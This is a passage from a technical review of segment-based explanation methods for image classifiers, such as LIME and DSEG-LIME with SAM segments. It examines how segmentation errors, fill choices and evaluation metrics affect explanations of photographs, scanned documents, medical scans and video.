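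### The missing comparison

Colin and colleagues compared heatmap methods but did not test learned segments or LIME. They also describe an earlier experiment with artificial images in which people had to identify the attributes that biased a classifier. People did no better with concept-based explanations, or with altered images that changed the classifier's output, than with no explanation. This suggests that concepts don't necessarily make a bias easier to find, although the concepts in that experiment were not SAM segments.

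There appears to be no published test in which people predict a classifier's output, detect a bias or diagnose an error after seeing either learned segments or superpixels. The existing studies therefore provide evidence about what people prefer, but do not show whether learned segments improve comprehension.

Small changes to Colin and colleagues' design would fill this gap. One group could train with LIME on SAM segments and another with LIME on a similar number of superpixels, using the same fill and scoring rule for both. A third group could see SAM segments highlighted at random, to measure how much the outlines alone help or mislead people. The test images would have to include cases where the object and the background point to different classes, since otherwise people could do well by naming the object. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50.

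### Readability and fidelity

Supporters of learned segments can reply that an explanation nobody can understand is useless, however faithful it is. Sun and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not enough, because users also have to understand the reasoning behind a decision. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a list of all the classifier's parameters, which would be completely faithful but which no person could use to predict anything.

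Their results also weaken the case for relying on automated scores. Across the three tasks, methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people. For the huskies and the leaves, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. Six methods are too few to conclude that fidelity harms comprehension, but the results show that a good deletion score cannot replace a test with people.

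The reply therefore establishes that explanations need to be readable. People cannot draw a conclusion from a superpixel's score if they cannot tell what the superpixel shows, and the strong preference for DSEG-LIME suggests that its regions at least make more sense to them. But a readable explanation can still be wrong and lead people to confidently mispredict the classifier's output. Colin and colleagues' experiment provides weak evidence of this, since people who saw the control heatmaps did slightly worse than people with no explanation on two of the three tasks.

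Sun and colleagues write that very large superpixels can make an explanation look more complete and easier to read while making it less accurate. The same could happen with whole objects. Most people will find a dog easier to recognise than its collar, but if the classifier relies on the collar, the outline of the dog won't help them predict the classifier's output for a dog without a collar.

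## How the segmenter's errors and preferences enter the explanation

An explanation built on learned segments can highlight only regions that the segmenter outlined. Readers see the highlighted shapes but usually cannot tell which masks SAM failed to produce or the software discarded. The harm depends on whether the classifier uses the part of the image where the error occurred.

### Five errors on one photograph

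Suppose a photograph shows a husky lying on a blanket in the snow, with a brick wall behind it and a small metal tag on its collar. Each row of the table pairs a segmentation error with a classifier that relies on the affected part of the image. DSEG-LIME generates the explanations.

| Error | What the classifier uses | What the user concludes | Warning in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM returns no mask for the snow, and its pixels join the husky | Snow | The husky matters | None, unless the full outline is visible |
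| The tag's mask is below the minimum size, so the software drops it | Tag | The husky matters | None |
| One mask covers the husky and the blanket | Blanket | The husky matters | The outline includes the blanket |
| SAM divides the wall into many pieces | Mainly the brick pattern | The wall does not matter | None, unless the user sees every score |
| One mask covers the wall and the snow | Snow | The background in general matters | The highlighted area is large and mixed |

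Each of the first three errors makes it seem that the classifier recognises the husky by its appearance. This explanation is so plausible that the user is unlikely to investigate.

A region that the segmenter misses affects DSEG-LIME and Explain Any Concept differently. Suppose the probability of "husky" is 0.9 with the snow visible and 0.2 without it, and nothing else matters. If DSEG-LIME adds the unsegmented snow to the husky's segment, the husky scores about 0.7. If Explain Any Concept leaves pixels outside every mask visible in all copies, the output is always 0.9 and every concept scores zero. Running the classifier once more with every concept hidden can reveal this problem, because the Shapley values sum to the output for the full image minus this output. If the sum is near zero when the full image's probability is 0.9, either the evidence lies outside the concepts or the fill failed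 to remove it. This check does not help with DSEG-LIME, which hides the snow together with the husky.

Splitting a region into several units can make it disappear from the explanation. Suppose an image has 21 units. The husky scores 0.2, seven pieces of wall score 0.1 each, and the other 13 units score zero. DSEG-LIME's cut-off, 1.5 standard deviations above the average, is then about 0.13, so the explanation highlights only the husky, although the wall contributes 0.7 in total. Knab and colleagues also provide maps that colour every unit by its score, and the wall would be visible on such a map.

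The most complete failure reported, and the easiest to notice, involved a photograph of a hermit crab that hardly stands out from the sand. SAM returned the whole image as one segment, so the explanation could not locate anything. SLIC did divide the image, so LIME could highlight part of it.

### Thin, branching and camouflaged objects

Zhang, Konz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models*, measured which objects cause trouble for SAM, SAM 2 and HQ-SAM, a version of SAM adapted for thin structures. One of their measures is the contour pixel rate:

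$$\text{CPR} = \frac{|C|}{|F|}$$

where *F* is the set of pixels in the object and *C* is the set of those less than five pixels from its edge. A solid square 100 pixels wide has a rate of 0.15. A straight branch 8 pixels wide has a rate of 1, because all of it is close to an edge.

The higher this rate, the less the segmenters' masks overlapped with the correct ones. The average rank correlation was −0.92 on artificial images and −0.79 on real images, leaving out antennas and wires, for which the relationship was weak. For real images, the team grouped objects with similar values and averaged each group before calculating the correlations, so individual objects would follow the trend less closely.

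The masks typically filled the gaps in dense, thin structures. A unit that looks like a tree may therefore include the sky between its branches, and its score would include whatever the sky contributes.

Low contrast also caused errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish texture features inside an object from those just outside it. The harder this was, the worse the masks tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.86 for fences but only 0.32 for deer photographed by wildlife cameras.

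In these tests on real images, the segmenters received a box around the object and usually some points inside and outside it. The team then kept the best of the returned masks. Explanation methods use the automatic mode, which has no such help. *SAM Struggles in Concealed Scenes* tested SAM without prompts on camouflaged animals, industrial defects and medical lesions, and found that it performed poorly.

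Zhang and colleagues trained SAM's mask decoder further on up to 1,024 images, which improved its average accuracy, but it still did worse on thin and branching objects, even those in the training images. Other networks, trained from scratch for the same datasets, did not drop as sharply in accuracy on these objects. The objects can therefore be segmented, and a specialised segmenter may provide better units for them.

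### Settings, texture and shape

The same segmenter can return very different masks when its settings change. In *TextureSAM*, Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025) tested SAM 2 with default and relaxed settings on 256 photographs with marked boundaries between textures. The relaxed settings increased the grid from 32 to 64 points per side and lowered the stability threshold for keeping a mask from 0.95 to 0.2. They also trained a version of SAM 2, called TextureSAM, on images in which they had replaced objects' textures.

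The table shows the average overlap with the marked regions, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, the team first merged all masks that overlapped a region, which removes the penalty for splitting it.

| Segmenter | Separate masks | Merged masks |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, default settings | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| SAM 2, relaxed settings | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| TextureSAM, relaxed settings | 0.47 | 0.75 |

With relaxed settings, SAM 2's masks together matched the textured regions much better, but they split each region into smaller pieces. An explanation using these masks would have split regions instead of missing ones. TextureSAM kept regions together more often but did worse on ordinary scenes, where its merged score was 0.55, compared with 0.65 for SAM 2 with the same settings.

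One point can yield several valid masks, as *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024) also notes, so the rules for choosing among them help determine the units too.

Researchers disagree about whether SAM relies more on texture or on shape. In *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) conclude that SAM is biased towards texture. Zhang, Konz and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that SAM mistakes a dense network of branches for the texture of a larger object. Cohen and colleagues conclude that SAM 2 is biased towards shape, because it outlines the individual elements of a texture instead of the whole textured region. In *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement*, Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2026) again attribute this splitting to a shape bias.

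The two observations can both be true even though their labels conflict. A segmenter could outline every pebble on a beach and still put a dense hedge and the gaps in it into one segment. An explanation would then divide the credit for the beach among many units, while the hedge's score would include the effect of the wall visible through the gaps. Knowing which objects the segmenter splits or merges is more useful here than deciding which bias it has.

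### Evidence from explanations themselves

These studies measured only the masks, and none built explanations from the faulty ones. A poor mask does not always produce a misleading score. If a tree's mask includes some sky that does not affect the classifier's output, the tree's score may hardly change. The studies also tested only models earlier than SAM 3, so they do not show how often SAM 3 makes the same errors.

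Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poorly identified concepts can make Explain Any Concept perform worse, and that SAM did less well on some other kinds of images in a preliminary study. Knab and colleagues come closest to measuring the segmenter's effect. They replaced SAM in DSEG-LIME with SAM 2 and with DETR, the older segmentation model whose regions often matched no recognisable concept. The table shows the results for EfficientNetB4 on 50 photographs, using plain LIME scoring.

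| Source of the units | Class changed after removal | Class preserved | Area of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 34 | 39 | 16% |
| DETR | 34 | 43 | 34% |
| SLIC | 21 | 37 | 15% |

DETR's less recognisable regions did as well as SAM 2's on removal and slightly better on preservation, but its explanations covered twice as much of the image. Larger regions have an advantage on both tests, so a good result does not show that the outlines match the evidence the classifier uses.

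### Randomising the target model

Knab and colleagues also tried to rule out segmentation bias directly. They randomised the target model's parameters in one check and its outputs in another, and counted the photographs for which feeding the explanation back led to a different prediction. The counts for EfficientNetB4 were 74 and 86 out of 100, and the team concluded that segmentation bias "does not inherently affect any model".

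The next table adds the other target models and the four superpixel algorithms, again with plain LIME scoring.

| Target model | Random parameters: DSEG-LIME | Random parameters: superpixels | Random outputs: DSEG-LIME | Random outputs: superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 74 | 67–70 | 86 | 76–87 |
| ResNet-101 | 85 | 81–92 | 95 | 91–96 |
| Vision transformer | 84 | 86–89 | 93 | 94–97 |
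| ConvNext-Tiny | 92 | 79–83 | 89 | 88–94 |

High counts suggest that the scores depend on the target model. This matters because an explanation that always highlighted the largest object would be worthless. But the counts are only indirect evidence, because if the randomised network makes the new prediction, it may choose a different class regardless of the explanation.

The conclusion about segmentation bias does not follow, because SAM receives no information from the target model and so returns the same masks before and after the randomisation. If a photograph has 21 units and DSEG-LIME highlights one to three of them, there are 1,561 possible explanations. Randomising the target model can change which of these appears, but if the software has dropped the mask for the husky's tag, none of them can isolate the tag.

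The superpixel results support this objection. SAM and the superpixel algorithms produce very different outlines, yet their counts are mostly close, and neither type of unit does consistently better. The checks therefore show little about how the outlines affect an explanation.

A better test would keep the segmentation fixed and use classifiers whose evidence is known. One classifier could respond only to the husky's head and another only to its body. If both explanations highlight the whole husky, the segmentation has hidden the difference by merging the head and body. One could also train a classifier to respond to a small sticker, then place the sticker across the border between the husky and the blanket. The highlighted area outside the sticker would show how much irrelevant material the segments add.

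### Grading explanations against object masks

Some evaluations measure how closely an explanation matches the outline of the object. The test becomes circular if SAM provides both the explanation's units and the mask used to grade it.

Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper, used SAM 2 masks as a substitute for the true outlines of objects. They defined two measures, which can be written as

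$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{Spill} = \frac{|E \setminus M|}{|E|}$$

where *E* is the region that the explanation highlights and *M* is the mask. High coverage and low spill count as good. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the mask on average. For LIME and SHAP, 30% or more of the highlighted region often lay outside the mask.

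Suppose a classifier uses only the husky's head, which makes up a quarter of the animal. An explanation that highlights exactly the head has 25% coverage and no spill. One that highlights SAM's mask of the whole husky has 100% coverage and no spill, so it scores better despite being less precise. If the classifier uses only the snow, a correct explanation has 0% coverage and 100% spill, so Petsiuk and colleagues' objection to such measures applies in full.

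Somani and Prasad wanted to know whether explanations could help train segmentation networks, and for this purpose it is reasonable to require that an explanation cover the whole object. They did not test explanations with learned segments as units. They acknowledge that an explanation may reflect the classifier correctly without covering the object. In their bird photographs, for example, a classifier may rely on the perch or the foliage.

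Their use of SAM 2 may be circular in a second way. In their opening example, SAM 2 produced masks from points supplied by the explanations. If the reference masks were made the same way, an explanation that highlighted the perch could lead SAM 2 to outline the perch, and the explanation would then agree well with the mask.

Outlines drawn by people avoid the circularity, but researchers who compare explanations with them still assume that the classifier uses the whole object. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their experiment with facial attributes, where a network that detects brown hair probably also uses other parts of the face. Overlap is a good measure of fidelity only when researchers know which region the classifier uses, as they do with Rashid and colleagues' artificial model.

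### Remedies and their limits

The improvement that takes the least computation is to report what the segmentation left out. DSEG-LIME's software already has the masks it dropped and the pixels it assigned to a neighbouring segment. Showing both beside the explanation would warn the user about the missing snow and the missing tag without running the classifier again.

A residual unit, as in Any Segment Explanation, can also reveal snow that SAM missed. The unit does not help if SAM has merged the husky with the blanket or divided the wall. It can cause leakage, because it often includes thin strips along object edges. If the husky is hidden while the residual is visible, these strips may still show the classifier the animal's outline.

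Comparing explanations from several segmentations can expose more kinds of error. Suppose an explanation based on SAM highlights the husky, while one based on SLIC highlights superpixels covering the husky's head and some of the wall. The two overlap on the head, so the user can then hide only the head. If this lowers the output as much as hiding the whole husky does, the head probably accounts for most of the husky's score.

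Agreement between segmentations is weaker evidence that they are correct if the models that produced them share weaknesses. SAM 2 and HQ-SAM both derive from SAM, and Zhang, Konz and colleagues found similar failures in all three. Comparing segmentations from these models may therefore miss errors they share.

Refining high-scoring units can separate things that a large segment combines, but DSEG-LIME did worse on Knab and colleagues' tests after its second round than after its first. With plain LIME scoring, removing the highlighted units changed the class of 45 of 100 photographs after the second round, compared with 72 after the first. Keeping only those units preserved the class in 63 cases instead of 77, and the time per explanation rose from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds. The highlighted area was almost the same, at 16% instead of 17%. These results do not prove that the finer explanations are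 less accurate, since a classifier may still recognise an object after losing a few of its parts.

Refinement also misses details inside units with low scores, and DSEG-LIME still depends on SAM to find the parts. Explain Any Concept has no second round, so it cannot recover details that SAM missed, as Rashid and colleagues point out.

Superpixels are a useful comparison, but they have their own bias towards colour edges. They tend to merge a white dog with the snow and split a black-and-white dog into patches. ShapBPT's regions also follow colour. When Rashid and colleagues removed colour from the rule for merging regions, the best overlap with the object fell by 24%. SAM also does worse on objects that resemble their surroundings, so SAM and superpixels could both fail on a camouflaged animal.

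A grid of squares avoids this shared weakness because its lines ignore the content of the image. If DSEG-LIME highlights the husky but a grid gives the highest scores to squares that contain only snow, the segmenter may have included that snow in the husky's unit. Judging by Pihlgren and Främling's results, about 400 altered copies are enough for a 7-by-7 grid. Repeating the test with the grid shifted by half a square would show whether the result depends on where the lines fall.

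The grid is too coarse to identify small details. In a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photograph, a 300-pixel tag fills about 1.5% of one square. A high score for that square could direct the user to the husky's neck, but the user would still have to test the tag, the collar and the fur separately.

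## Documents, medical scans and video

The meaningful parts of a scanned invoice are pieces of text, and those of a CT scan are organs. For such images, several teams have taken their units from more specialised models, such as text detectors and organ segmenters. Switching models usually changes both the number of units and their outlines, so either change could be responsible for an improvement.

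### Text boxes and grids on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* has the most informative comparison. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They used LIME with a black fill to explain the model's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories it often confuses.

The units were superpixels, boxes that a learned text detector had drawn around pieces of text, or the cells of a regular grid. The team also combined text boxes with grid cells, keeping the boxes whole and dividing the rest of the page into cells.

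Repeatability was measured by running LIME several times on the same page, with new random copies each time, and calculating the rank correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the ranking was the same every time.

| Units | Repeatability | Local fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
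| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did best on both insertion and deletion, and their insertion area was twice SLIC's. Part of this lead may come from the test itself, because text boxes do not cover the space between them. If that space stays visible throughout, the insertion test starts from a white page with black boxes on it, whereas with SLIC it starts from a completely black page.

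The 4×4 grid, which doesn't depend on the page's content, gave the most repeatable scores. It also beat SLIC on local fit and insertion, but not on deletion. Much of the improvement over superpixels therefore doesn't require a text detector.

The grid's repeatability probably comes from having only 16 units. If LIME's copies count about equally and greatly outnumber the units, the random error in a unit's score is roughly

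$$\text{error} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of copies and *σ* is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. With 1,000 copies and a *σ* of 0.1, the random error is about 0.006, however many units there are. But the scores themselves get smaller as the number of units grows. If they sum to 0.8, the average score is 0.05 with 16 units, about eight times the random error. With 300 units it is 0.003, about half the random error, so chance largely determines the ranking.

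The results for the combined units support this explanation, because the text boxes stay the same and only the number of background units changes. Replacing the single background unit with a 30×10 grid lowered repeatability from 0.875 to 0.615, below SLIC's. With the grid, the insertion area was also lower than SLIC's, even though every text box was still a separate unit.

Repeatable scores can still be uninformative. A grid cell that covers a sixteenth of the page may get the same score every time without showing which line of text inside it mattered.

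Adding a single background unit to the text boxes raised the local fit but lowered the insertion area and gave the worst deletion area in the table. LIME blacks out all the paper around the text in half of its copies. If this change causes most of the variation in the output, the surrogate can fit the output well while ranking the text boxes badly.

### Identification codes

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that reveals their category. Earlier research found that these codes affect 25% to 50% of classifiers' predictions and accuracy drops substantially when the codes are obscured. A good explanation should therefore highlight the code on some pages.

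The team checked 60 pages. With text boxes as units, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked the code among its top five units on five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71. The team attributes these low ranks to superpixels that merge the code with its surroundings.

This comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because it includes only pages where text boxes ranked the code first. SLIC may have found the code on other pages where text boxes did not. Hiding only the code on each page would also have shown whether the classifier relied on it there. Even so, the comparison is unusually good evidence for specialised units, because other researchers had already established that classifiers use this shortcut.

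The number of units explains repeatability, but it doesn't explain this result. A 4×4 grid has very few units, but it could only show the user which part of the page contains the code. Identifying the code itself requires a unit that fits it closely.

A text detector can also miss features that a classifier relies on. If a classifier recognised invoices by their punch holes, an explanation with only text boxes as units could not show this.

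### Organs as units in CT scans

The target model in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) is itself a segmentation network, which marks the lymph nodes and spleen on CT scans for planning radiotherapy. A second network, TotalSegmentator, outlined the organs used as units.

They compared three kinds of units:

- whole organs, about nine per explanation
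- regular blocks that ignore anatomy, typically several hundred
- hybrids, which are the same blocks cut along the borders of organs

They hid units by giving them the density of air and calculated Shapley values for several aspects of the network's output. One was the network's support for the tissue it had marked on the original scan. Another was its tendency to mark additional tissue on the altered copies, which they treated as false positives.

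With hybrid units, one part of an organ sometimes made the false positives more likely while another part of the same organ made them less likely. A whole-organ unit would hide this difference because it has only a single score. The evidence comes from example maps of one patient, so it doesn't show how common these opposite effects are.

The next table shows how well each kind of unit separated important from unimportant regions. The score is the gap between the two removal curves used in the symmetric relevance gain, rescaled so that different outputs can be compared. Higher scores are better.

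| Output explained | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the originally marked tissue | 0.678 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| Overlap with the original marking | 0.587 | 0.839 | 0.696 |
| False positives | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.665 |

Regular blocks did best in the first two rows, but Brioso and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair. A block may contain the lymph nodes that the network is supposed to find, and hiding them destroys the marking. The blocks also cover tissue that TotalSegmentator does not label, which the other two kinds of units leave out.

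Whole organs gave by far the fewest units but the lowest values in the first two rows, so having fewer units does not always improve an explanation. Hybrids and blocks have more similar numbers of units, so comparing them is a better test of whether following the organs' borders helps. It helped only with false positives. These results come from eight scans, and no clinicians evaluated the explanations.

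An explanation based on whole organs took about an hour with 1,000 altered copies. Hybrids took two hours and blocks took two and a half, and both needed 2,000 copies.

A standard anatomical atlas can divide brain scans into regions that have the same names in every patient. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares atlas regions with grids and superpixels. According to the paper, each scan must first be aligned with the atlas, and large regions can dominate the rankings unless the scores are adjusted for area.

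*RegionFM* (2026) builds such regions into the classifier. The classifier processes each region separately and combines the results in an additive model, so explaining its output does not require hiding any regions. This method cannot be applied to an existing classifier that was not designed this way.

### A black fill that looks like a benign tumour

The fill can cause particular problems in medical images. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, trained a ResNet-50 to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. The model predicted "benign" with 96% probability for a completely black image. Benign tumours often appear as dark patches on ultrasound, so the black fill looked like evidence of one.

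Suppose the classifier gives an image of a benign tumour a "benign" probability of 0.98, and hiding every unit lowers this only to 0.96. The Shapley values then sum to 0.02, so the tumour can get a high score only if other units get negative scores that almost cancel it. In an image of a malignant tumour, black patches over healthy tissue could lower the probability of "malignant", and the healthy tissue would get credit for evidence it does not contain.

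Kong and colleagues therefore filled hidden units with random pixels that matched the average brightness and variation of the dataset. Running the classifier on an image made entirely of the new fill would show whether this fill also biases the classifier towards one diagnosis. This check takes one classifier run and is worth doing for any fill.

Accurate anatomical outlines do not remove the problem of choosing a fill for hidden regions. *3D ReX* (2025) reports an experiment with a classifier that detects strokes on brain scans. With a fill of zero, the explanation highlighted an area close to the stroke. With a fill from a healthy person's scan, it highlighted a different part of the brain, and filling with the mean value produced no usable explanation. Tissue samples pose a similar problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that LIME's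 altered copies often look unlike real tissue.

### Medical versions of SAM

Knab and colleagues point out that DSEG-LIME can use versions of SAM adapted to a particular field. Kong and colleagues tested two such versions, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, as sources of units for explaining their ultrasound classifier. Other researchers had trained both further on large collections of medical images.

On insertion, the original SAM did much better than either medical version. Kong and colleagues found that this was because its explanations showed almost the whole image. They therefore proposed the Effect Score, which penalises large explanations:

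$$\text{Effect Score} = (1-a)\,\frac{I + (1-D)}{2}$$

Here *I* is the insertion area, *D* is the deletion area and *a* is the average share of the image visible as the explanation's regions accumulate. The table shows results on BUSI, the public dataset.

| Source of the units | Insertion | Deletion | Effect Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, largest version | 0.868 | 0.550 | 0.177 |
| MedSAM | 0.577 | 0.600 | 0.361 |
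| SAM-Med2D | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.379 |

These averages imply that *a* was about 73% for SAM and 27% for SAM-Med2D. SAM-Med2D's higher Effect Score comes entirely from this difference, because its insertion area was lower and its deletion area about the same. Training on medical images produced more selective units, which is useful in itself, but the score can also be high for small regions that explain little. A tiny region with insertion and deletion areas of 0.5 would score almost 0.5, higher than any segmenter in the table.

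LIME with ordinary superpixels had an Effect Score of 0.507 on the same images, so a medical segmenter alone did not improve on it. Kong and colleagues' full method, LCE, reached 0.557. It prompts SAM-Med2D with points from a Grad-CAM heatmap and boxes around LIME's superpixels. The units therefore depend partly on the target model's behaviour, unlike those from SAM's automatic mode, but LCE may miss evidence that neither Grad-CAM nor LIME highlights.

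Five sonographers ranked LCE's explanations alongside those of six other methods. On average, each put LCE first 64 times on BUSI, compared with 56 for the next-best method, and 52 times on a private dataset, compared with 40. They saw the correct diagnosis and ranked the explanations by how much the highlighted regions contributed to it and how easy they were to understand. The study so measured preference and agreement with medical knowledge but did not test whether the sonographers could predict the classifier's output.

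**Restricting explanations to the lesion.** Some methods remove the parts of an explanation that fall outside the medically relevant region. *SegX* (Zhang, Zhu and Luo, 2025) keeps only the part of a heatmap that lies inside a segmentation network's mask of the lesion. This raised the overlap with clinicians' outlines for every combination of dataset, classifier and explanation method tested. For SHAP explanations of a ResNet on skin images, for example, the overlap rose from 0.125 to 0.136.

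An accurate mask will usually raise this overlap whatever the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises skin cancer by a ruler beside the mole, SegX removes the ruler from the explanation and leaves only the part on the mole. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can hide a classifier's reliance on irrelevant regions. They add a certainty score based on how much the original heatmap overlaps with the mask, so users can take a low score as a sign that the classifier may be relying on something outside the mole, such as the ruler.

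*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM often missed the regions that radiologists had marked on 921 chest X-rays. The explanations may have been wrong, or the classifier may have used other parts of the images. Restricting explanations to the marked regions would make it impossible to tell which.

### Tracking objects through a video

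In a video, a unit has to follow an object from frame to frame. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis*, a method from a 2022 paper of the same name, did this before SAM 2 existed. It used optical flow, an estimate of how the image moves between frames, to keep a hidden patch on the same object.

In *Here comes the SAM*, Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb used SAM 2 to track segments and treated each segment as one LIME unit. Hiding a dancer, for example, blacks out the dancer in every frame. Pixels that SAM 2 did not segment formed an additional unit. The tests came from *REVEX* (2024), a framework that adapts LIME, SHAP, RISE and other methods to video.

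In one study, researchers explained three models that recognise human actions, using 30 videos that all three had classified correctly. The baseline was a version of SLIC that groups pixels across space and time.

| Test | Units | TimeSformer | TPN | TANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | SAM 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Insertion | SLIC | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | SAM 2 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
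| Deletion | SLIC | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

SAM 2 did worse than SLIC in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other, which was on insertion. Paiva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better segmentation makes explanations more faithful, and argue that these tests undervalue whole objects because they favour fine-grained changes. Large units can do worse on deletion, but they often have an advantage on insertion, where SAM 2 did not lead either. The paper does not report how many units each method produced, so it is hard to know how much unit size affected the results.

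In a video of tap dancing, SLIC highlighted the dancer's shoes, while SAM 2 highlighted the whole dancer. Paiva and colleagues consider the whole dancer more faithful because tap dancing involves the entire body. But the model may well recognise tap dancing by the shoes, in which case SLIC's explanation is more precise. Hiding only the shoes, and then only the rest of the dancer, would help settle the question.

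SAM 2's segments can also break up or lose their objects when the camera moves quickly or the scene changes abruptly. A unit may then cover the dancer in the first half of the video and something else in the second, and its single score combines the two. SAM 2 often took several hours to process a 300-frame video on a powerful consumer graphics card, so the team dropped every other frame.

Hiding an object throughout a video removes both its appearance and its movement, so even with perfect tracking, a single score cannot show which of the two the model relied on. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises "put down plate" and might rely on either the sight of the plate or the downward movement.

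Their method, which does not use SAM 2, searches for two masks, one for the important pixels and one for the important frames. It blurs the unimportant pixels and replaces each unimportant frame with a copy of the nearest important one. These copies freeze the movement but keep the objects visible. A similar test of tracked segments could compare the effect of hiding the plate with that of freezing the video.

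### Suitable outlines or fewer units

An experiment can separate the effect of the units' outlines from the effect of their number only by keeping one of them fixed. *MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) divided images of blood cells and skin lesions into about 100 units with each of four algorithms, none of which was a learned segmenter. One of the four, Voronoi, divides an image by position alone.

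MOXIE searches for sets of units that keep the classifier's confidence close to its original level when the rest of the image is blacked out. Its main measure is higher when fewer units are needed. On the blood cell images, it averaged 0.512 for SLIC, 0.554 for Voronoi, 0.669 for Felzenszwalb's algorithm and 0.675 for Watershed.

Voronoi did at least as well as SLIC, so following visible edges brought no clear benefit when the number of units was the same. Felzenszwalb's algorithm and Watershed did better, but their units vary more in size and the measure counts units instead of area. In Chowdhury and Dubey's examples, these two algorithms kept fewer units but showed more of the image. Learned segments also vary greatly in size, so counting them could make explanations that use them look more compact than they are.

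On documents, having fewer units seems to explain most of the gain in repeatability, and probably much of the gain in local fit, because a 4×4 grid achieves both without detecting any text. Suitable outlines also let an explanation isolate a small piece of evidence, as with the identification codes, that superpixels merge with its surroundings and a coarse grid can't separate. The CT results suggest a similar but weaker benefit for false positives, and the video results show no measured benefit from SAM 2.

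It is still unknown how much of the text boxes' lead on insertion comes from their outlines, because the document study did not match the number of SLIC superpixels to the number of text boxes on each page. Matching these numbers and adding a control with randomly placed boxes of the same sizes would separate the effect of the outlines from the effect of the number of segments.
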